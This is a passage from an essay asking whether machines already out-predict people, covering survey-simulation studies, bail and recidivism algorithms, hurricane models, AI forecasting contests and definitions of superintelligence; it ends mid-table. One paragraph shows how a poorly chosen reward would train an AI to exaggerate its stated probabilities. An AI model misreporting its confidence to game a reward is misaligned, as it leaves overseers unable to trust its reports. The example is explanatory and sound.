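Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in November 2026 with a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later.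 The researchers gave the language model various information about each person, withheld the answers it had to predict, and counted how often it chose the right answer.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
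| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees with demographic facts and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model with the interview and survey, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Studies of this kind often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves. Claude with the interview and survey scores 92% on that measure, but this overstates how well it knows the person, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The share of the gap between 75% and 100% that a model closes is more informative. Claude closes about two thirds of it and the specially trained model nearly four fifths, which are both substantial achievements. The decision trees, a much older technique, did as well as Claude, although they needed other participants' answers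 to the same questions and Claude did not.

The interviews did not help the model predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one where a player decides how much of a sum to share. The model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while people who played again two weeks later differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. With either set of information, the model predicted more rational behavior than people showed.

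Language models do much worse when they have only demographic facts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. None beat the best simple statistical predictor using the same facts, and on the international questions they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models relied too much on stereotypes. For example, a person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

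Other tests point the same way:

- *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared models with European survey data. Within a country, one model's predictions had an average correlation of just 0.027 with people's answers, while a regression on five facts such as age, education and income typically reached 0.21.
- *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used three models to predict the answers of 340 people to two questions. A statistical model with six background facts did better in four of the six comparisons, and the other two were too close to call.

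More information about a person doesn't always make predictions about them more accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models rich data about each individual and found no significant gain in accuracy over demographic facts alone. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but the 2025 study tested models on outcomes unlike the data they had been given. An interview about someone's life and views contains much more about their politics, religion and family than about how they would split money with a stranger. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar limit in earlier research, where a model trained on survey data filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that weren't in the survey.

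A low average error may not reflect much knowledge of individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to the population average. Such predictions are usually close because most people are near the average, but they are inaccurate for unusual people whom a friend could easily describe.

These tests compare language models with statistical predictors or with people's own consistency, so they can't show whether a model that has read a two-hour interview with someone would predict that person better than their spouse would. The argument's first premise depends on that comparison.

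### Predicting a person and knowing one

Harari's phrase that algorithms will know you better than you know yourself suggests more than accurate prediction. Understanding a person also involves grasping why they respond as they do and what it means to them. A recommender may correctly give hospital jokes a low score for a man who can't laugh at them this year, without any representation of his reasons. His wife may know those reasons and still misjudge which of two jokes he will prefer.

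Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, argues that no algorithm could know people better than they know themselves, however good its predictions. Razinsky sees self-knowledge as a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience, which helps to make people who they are, rather than a stock of facts that somebody else could have more of. Razinsky applies this to an example from Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay and said that an algorithm tracking his eyes on a beach might have known when he was 14. In Razinsky's view, the algorithm would have detected where he was looking, but it would not have known him as gay in the way he later knew himself, because coming to see himself that way, with whatever difficulty or relief it brought, is part of what being gay is for him.

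Razinsky also accepts that people know themselves badly, but does not think this makes the algorithm's task easy, because the gaps in people's self-knowledge are part of them too. A narcissist's colleagues can see his narcissism, while his own failure to see it protects him from feeling worthless. A complete and unbiased record of him would leave out his distorted view of himself, which is an essential part of him.

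Razinsky considers the practical reply that companies can predict people from data without knowing their inner lives. He calls this only a partial answer, because the industry also promises deeper insight into people and should be judged on that promise. This is a fair criticism of the advertising, but it doesn't answer the practical claim, because someone can hack people, in Harari's sense, without sharing their point of view.

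A stronger reply is that the objection applies to people as much as to machines. Friends, spouses and therapists don't have your first-person view of your life either, and Razinsky says that a spouse's knowledge of you differs in kind from your own. Yet we readily say that the narcissist's colleagues know something about him that he doesn't. An outside view can also take his blindness into account, as when a colleague can predict both that he will boast and that he will deny boasting. A system with enough records of him might do the same. No outsider can have the experience of being him, which is a good reason not to say that a machine knows him better than he knows himself in every sense, but it doesn't show that a machine must know him less well than his friends do.

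The argument that superintelligence has partly arrived needs only the claim about prediction, so Razinsky's objection does not affect its first premise. The more modest reading of Harari's phrase, that a machine can predict your responses better than you can, can be tested. On the MovieLens evidence, it is false for most films people haven't seen yet and close to true for old favourites with thousands of ratings.

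## How far do machines beat people at other predictions, and is there a ceiling?

The people who lost to recommenders and personality models were mostly amateurs. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have also tested machines against people who make predictions for a living. At first, the "machine" was a formula that a clerk could work out on paper.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table gives the same answer to everyone who applies it to those facts. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had compared the two methods in predicting outcomes such as success in training or on parole. In all but one, the statistical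 method did about as well as the expert or better.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. By one count, the formula was clearly more accurate in just under half of the studies, the two were about equally accurate in just under half, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 6%. By other counts, the formula was more accurate in as few as 33% and the expert in as many as 16%. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate. More experienced experts did no better relative to the formula, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

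Formulas can beat experts partly because people are better at choosing facts than at combining them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula could beat experts even if it gave every fact the same weight, provided that somebody had picked sensible facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Experts weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that a computer can therefore outdo the people it imitates if it learns to give their average answer, because their individual errors cancel out.

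Cunningham adds that the early formulas beat people in cases that depended on only a few facts. Computers took about another 70 years to match people at many judgements that depend on a lot of detail, such as recognising what is in a photograph.

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should beat the formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg, the colleague should ignore the formula. In practice, experts think they have found such an exception far too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which experts saw the formula's answer and could overrule it, and found that they usually did worse than if they had always followed the formula.

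### Bail and reoffending

An American judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York told its judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court, which makes the decision largely a prediction task. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the records of several hundred thousand defendants in New York City, using the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. They estimated that decisions based on its predictions could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with as many people jailed as under the judges, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

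These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have come back to court. The judge may have noticed something that the records leave out, such as a family waiting in the courtroom or a defendant who seemed ready to run. If judges used such signs to choose the right people to jail, the algorithm would underestimate the risk of releasing them, and its advantage would be smaller than it appears.

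Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar cases. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so they knew the outcomes and didn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of these defendants to jail, until its release rate matched that of a strict judge. The defendants it left free failed to appear less often than those the strict judges released.

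The judges also released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return, a result that needs no correction. Even a model that only imitated the judges made better decisions than they did, as we would expect from Cunningham's argument about inconsistency. But all of this is a simulation on past cases. Judges given such predictions might overrule them, as other experts do, and might have good reasons to care about more than attendance.

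Machines have a more mixed record at predicting reoffending. Many American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked who would reoffend within two years. The average worker was right about 62% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. A majority vote among 20 workers was right 67% of the time, as was a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

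*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got the same result under the same conditions. But the workers in the original study were told after every answer whether they were right, and judges don't get that feedback. Without it, people did worse than the algorithms. They also predicted far too many crimes when reoffending was rare, and extra information about the defendant helped them less than it helped the algorithms. So the tools beat lay people in conditions closer to those of a courtroom. Both are still wrong about many defendants, and because the records show arrests rather than crimes, a defendant who commits a crime but isn't arrested is counted as not reoffending.

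### Hurricanes

The gain in weather forecasting is larger and more recent. For decades, forecasters relied on computer models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The newer AI models learn from past weather records how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and they run in minutes. The US National Hurricane Center began using them in June 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the US government's main physics model, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami.

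The lead continued in 2026. Agence France-Presse (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that DeepMind's model predicts a storm three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model's forecasts with the official ones for the season up to 6 September. The model's storm track errors were smaller at every forecast range he highlights, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

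The forecasters who lost here were an organised group of professionals who could consult every available model, including DeepMind's, before issuing a forecast. They are much harder to beat than a friend guessing which jokes you like. Hurricane tracks suit machine learning unusually well, because the atmosphere follows stable laws, the archives are huge and forecasts can be checked within days.

### The error that nobody can remove

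Even a perfect model of the atmosphere would have some irreducible error, because differences too small for any instrument to record grow into large ones. Such error can leave a machine little room to do better than a competent person.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who forecasts 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any forecast *f*, the general formula is:

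*expected Brier score = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²*

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (a shrug) | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 (the best possible) | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a person who forecasts 0.6 is off by ten percentage points, but knowing the exact odds would improve their Brier score by only 0.01 on average. Overconfidence hurts the score more than it seems to, since a forecast of 0.9 does no better on average than a forecast of 0.5.

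A difference this small is also hard to detect. Suppose one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6 for each of 100 unrelated events like this one. The second forecaster scores at least as well as the first if 65 or fewer of the events happen. The chance of that is about one in six, so a perfect forecaster can easily fail to stand out in a contest of 100 questions.

Even a gain of 0.01 in a forecasting score may be worth a lot of money. Someone who knows that an event has a probability of 0.7 can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it happens, and expect to make about 17%. The result of one such bet proves little, but a program that finds hundreds of them can make a large profit.

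The ceiling also depends on what the predictor knows. If a reliable poll moves the true probability, given everything known, from 0.7 to 0.95, the best expected score falls from 0.21 to less than 0.05. A machine that has reached the ceiling for the evidence it has cannot improve its expected score through more intelligence alone, but it may still pass people by collecting more evidence.

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of how well improved methods can predict outcomes from a fixed set of data (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American children, born in large cities around 2000, from birth to age nine and recorded almost 13,000 facts about each family. They invited others to predict six things about the children's lives at 15, including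 their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. As in the Netflix contest, the organisers kept some of the answers hidden.

One hundred and sixty teams submitted predictions, many of them using complex machine learning. The organisers scored them with R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than giving everyone the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark that used four facts about each family did almost as well. The teams tended to get the same families wrong, so the choice of method made little difference.

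Most likely, the survey missed much of what shaped these children's lives, or some of it was chance. It's harder to tell how much a machine could have learned from asking a million families the same questions, since 4,000 families is a small sample for learning what 13,000 facts mean. Still, far more computing power and better techniques barely improved the predictions here.

### World events as the live test

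Forecasting elections, wars and interest rates is now the best test of whether people are already near a ceiling. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think relatively few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave a machine room to pull far ahead. In forecasting, they wrote, irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people working in teams with simple software to help them. They made the same prediction about persuasion.

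The trained people they had in mind are rare. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, then waited to see what happened. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group who were reliably good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters, and machines are usually compared with them.

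The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares them in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. All its questions are about the future, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

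*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions in the first round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported that the leading models had overtaken the general public, but that the best of them, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, about a year's progress, and projected that it would close in November 2026.

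The gap between machines and superforecasters closed a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for current information. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces a final answer. The system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters in an early count of the database questions, where a machine's ability to look up many figures helps most.

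By October, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Guesswork scores 50. Harford explains that a forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list of events that all happened. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 68.9 and 100 is impossible to close.

### How good is the evidence of parity?

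The superforecasters on that scoreboard made their forecasts in 2024. They answered different questions from the ones today's machines answer, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these people also worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally argue with one another and revise. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is sound. It also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about teams in particular.

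Good Judgment also suspects that the machines copy the market price, which forecasters can see on the benchmark's market questions. That price is a good forecast made by many people. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every forecaster on the scoreboard with the simple strategy of repeating the price. Of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie on these questions may therefore mostly show that neither side could add much to the market price.

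This criticism doesn't apply to the database questions. Collaborative filtering also relies entirely on other people's judgement, so that reliance isn't new. But the criticism matters for the idea that machines could replace the people they rely on, because a system that uses market prices needs somebody to set them.

Earlier claims of parity had a different weakness. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis by the forecasting site Metaculus, discusses a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on questions that were already settled. The analysis notes that some of the system's search results could have given away the answers, although its developers detected such leaks in only 1.65% of the results.

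### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs the fairest direct comparison of bots and people. In its FutureEval contests, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answer the same questions as the bots, at about the same time. In the early 2026 contest, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals' answers, and separately combined the answers of the ten bots that did best on a different set of questions.

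The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened, divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the average scores from the six contests that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists:

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
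| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave an outcome a 49% chance where the professionals gave it 60%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 59.8%. The professionals' lead in the latest contest and the change since the spring are both far too small to rule out luck.

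Individual professionals have fared a little better. Four of the ten finished the summer ahead of every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots' combined score also depends heavily on which bots are included. When Metaculus combined all 274, the score fell to −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading that season and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but says these are more like exhibition results than a rigorous match. The autumn season runs until 1 January 2027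 (Metaculus, 2026).

As of December 2026, neither machines nor people are clearly ahead on ordinary questions about world events. The best machines are probably better when an answer depends on working through a lot of data, and the professionals have a very small lead in the one contest where both sides face the same questions on equal terms. In July, Scott Alexander guessed on his blog Astral Codex Ten that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

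### Has the prediction failed?

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their claims about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. On forecasting, that is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that machines would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and a tie is consistent with that. The reply may still turn out to be right, because a steadily improving machine would also tie with people just before overtaking them.

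Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expects the next two years to settle it. If the bots level off where the best people are, there may be something special about that level, but if they keep improving, the same could happen with other skills.

Some signs already suggest that neither people nor machines have reached the limit. De Neufville notes that bots can't open some web pages that people can read, are sometimes too confident and occasionally get the rules of probability wrong. If a system with these faults can match the best forecasters, fixing them should make it more accurate still. Bots also find evidence that people rarely have time to look for. Preseen's bot worked through election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia,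 and de Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. By reading more than people have time to, a machine could pass a limit that seems fixed to them.

Machines may not be able to pass the best forecasters by much. The worked example shows that someone who puts 0.6 on an event with a true probability of 0.7 has little to gain from a more accurate estimate, and the best people may already be closer than that. The comparison is also becoming harder to interpret, because top forecasters now use AI for their own research. A human win in 2026 is therefore partly due to AI.

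At present, the machines' clearest advantage is cost. Alexander asked one AI service how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes and for eight dollars, it consulted 212 sources and estimated 7%. A second service estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Alexander's July review also reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Speed helps to explain such a result, because a program that can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week doesn't have to be much wiser than other bettors.

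### Questions that scores don't cover

Most forecasting contests test predictions of whether something will happen, but people making decisions usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems it tested did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that machines had since improved but remained behind the top superforecasters.

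Questions about causes are harder still, and the answers are hard to grade. If a party wins an election and the economy then shrinks, nobody can rerun the year with the other party in power. The institute is therefore testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Human and AI forecasters have both done badly at predicting progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions drawn up in 2000, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One missed forecast at 5% proves little, but Alexander says both have underestimated the field year after year. Past frequencies are a poor guide when a field changes faster than its history suggests, and machines that have learned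 to rely on them make the same mistake as people.

### What "better than people" amounts to

Cunningham distinguishes several standards for machines. The easiest is to make smaller errors than people do on average, which the joke recommender did. A harder one is to beat a group's combined answer, and another is to beat the best individual. The hardest is to beat the best person on every question, even when that is a different person each time. The table shows how far machines have got on the tasks in this section.

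| Task | Strongest human rival that machines have beaten | Rival still level or ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction from a few facts | The typical expert | An expert who knows a decisive extra fact |
| Return to court after bail | The typical judge, in simulations | None tested |
| Reoffending | Untrained people without feedback | Groups of 20 untrained people with feedback |
| Path of a hurricane | Professional forecasters with all available models | None known |
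| Strength of a hurricane | None clearly | The same professional forecasters |
| World events, ordinary questions | The general public | A team of ten professionals |
| World events, conditional questions | None clearly | Superforecasters |

No machine has met the hardest standard on any of these tasks. The argument's first premise is that machines beat people at some predictions about people. This is true for bail and many clinical cases, and machines also beat people at predicting hurricane tracks. But the size of the advantage varies. For hurricane tracks, it gives about a day of extra warning. Where most of the error is irreducible, as it may be for a teenager's grades or a close election, even the best possible machine would do only slightly better than a sensible person with the same facts.

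## Do the standard definitions of superintelligence admit narrow predictors?

The argument's second premise defines superintelligence as beating people at cognitive tasks. Writers have been defining the term, or earlier versions of it, since 1965. A definition has to specify what a machine must do, on how many tasks, and which people it must outperform. Whether a recommendation system qualifies depends almost entirely on how many tasks the definition requires.

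### Good and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A recommender that beats your friends at guessing which jokes you'll like falls far short of this.

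In a remark reproduced on organism.earth, Good gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. His argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" requires a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

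This argument requires superiority in only one of the activities, designing machines. A machine that surpassed every engineer at that, and was hopeless at everything else, could start the same process. Narrow superiority could therefore matter enormously in the right task. Predicting which clips a viewer will finish isn't that task, because getting better at it doesn't make a system better at designing its successor.

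*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) relaxes "all" slightly by defining a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which allows it to do worse than humans in a few. The fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Predicting what people will like is arguably a small part of social skill, which also includes calming an argument or noticing that a colleague is lying. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so his definition can exclude a recommender only for doing so little, not for being mere statistics.

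Most later writers start from Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Erler and Müller (2025) quote in full in *AI as IA*. By this definition, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Bostrom added that the chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is smart only at chess. But he also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one domain and are useless outside it. Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples, the latter a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

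This allowance gives the label claim some support. A defender may say that TikTok owns a domain-specific superintelligence for predicting viewers if the system vastly surpasses people at that task. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the joke recommender's lead over friends and relatives was not vast. Even if TikTok's system passed such a test, the defender would have to keep the word "domain-specific", because saying simply that superintelligence has arrived uses the definition that Deep Fritz fails.

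These definitions require breadth specifically to exclude such systems. Another of Bostrom's wordings refers to "many very general cognitive domains", and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that it needs the words "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

### Intelligence as prediction and steering

A recommender might seem more likely to qualify under a definition based on prediction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, defines intelligence by the work it does. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another form of energy into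 motion. Likewise, under this definition, anything that predicts the world and steers it towards particular outcomes is intelligent, however it works inside.

Predictions can be scored objectively because there is only one reality to check them against, but the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose an AI thinks an event is 80% likely, and its makers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports 80%, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. If it reports 100%, it earns 0.8 on average, so this reward would train it to exaggerate. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score removes that incentive. Steering has no comparable score, because two equally skilled generals may be trying to bring about opposite results.

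On this account, a recommender has a little intelligence. It predicts how a viewer will respond, and it steers in a simple way by filling the feed with whatever best serves its owner's target. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar examples from two domains they describe as narrow. The stock market predicts short-term share prices far better than any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any individual.

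*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another part of the supplement, sets a much higher standard for superintelligence. It uses "superhuman AI" for a system that has whatever general ability separates people from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, though it may still lose to the best people at a few tasks. It reserves "superintelligent AI" for a system that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with in any practically important domain. The book mostly uses the two terms interchangeably. It calls AI superintelligent when "it exceeds every human at almost every mental task", as quoted in an online *Book Review*.

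Anything that does some predicting and steering counts as intelligent, but superintelligence requires doing both better than people in almost every domain. An argument that goes from "prediction is intelligence" to "superhuman prediction is superintelligence" leaves out that requirement.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the definition for treating understanding and action as one ability. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it can't drive the car or clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two are hard to separate because good prediction often takes planning, as when a physicist must design an experiment to find out what will happen. Recommenders do a little of this. X, for example, moves some posts by unknown authors up the feed to learn who responds to them, although people designed that experiment. If Reason is right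 that prediction and action are separate abilities, the case for calling these systems superintelligent is even weaker, because a superhuman predictor would have only one of them.

### The bar since 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and contrasts it with "innovative AI tools" that may bring health and prosperity. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence means "not merely smarter tools". Under this distinction, a video feed is plainly a tool. If recommendation systems were already superintelligent, the signatories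 would be trying to prevent the development of something already in use.

Other recent definitions are similar. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), written for Microsoft, describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that level. Malo Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that there is no single standard definition, but he defined superintelligence as better than any human at every cognitive task and probably better than all humans combined.

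The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as having superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". It explicitly excludes two of DeepMind's own systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, because each is superhuman in only one domain. AlphaGo plays the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It is a narrow predictor, like a recommender, but is much further ahead of people at its task than a recommender is.

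Genewein and colleagues also replaced the individual opponent with an organised group. An ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and work at least ten times faster than they do. With 20,000 experts, it would have at most one year to beat 200,000 person-years of work. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could invent an ASI and give it the problem, and no machine could ever count as superintelligent.

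A recommender might fail this test even at recommending. Experts with 2010 technology have computers and matrix factorisation, which helped to win the Netflix Prize in 2009, so they would build a recommender rather than guess what each viewer wants to watch. TikTok's system would then have to beat the best one that 20,000 people could build in ten years. It might well win, since it has newer chips and far more data, but the test would then be comparing two machines. The margin could also be small, given how little accuracy the Netflix Prize contestants gained in almost three years.

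Genewein and colleagues are less strict about the level of ability than about its range. They accept that a system at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't say the same of a system that is far above expert level at one task.

### A score for general intelligence

Genewein and colleagues don't define an exact threshold. They rely instead on the idea that intelligence is a continuous quantity, which two of them had tried to capture in a formula nearly twenty years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for any machine. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only ranks people against other people. Their score involves no human opponent at all:

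*intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of [2^(−K(environment)) × value the agent achieves in it]*

An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is a task that gives the agent information and rewards its actions. The value is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe. A prediction task fits this scheme if the reward depends on accuracy.

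K(environment) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, because adding 2 each time is a simpler rule than 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which gives the same four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4 and then 58.

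Suppose there were only five environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A specialist is perfect in the third and useless in the others. A generalist scores 0.6 in all five.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's points | Generalist's value | Generalist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
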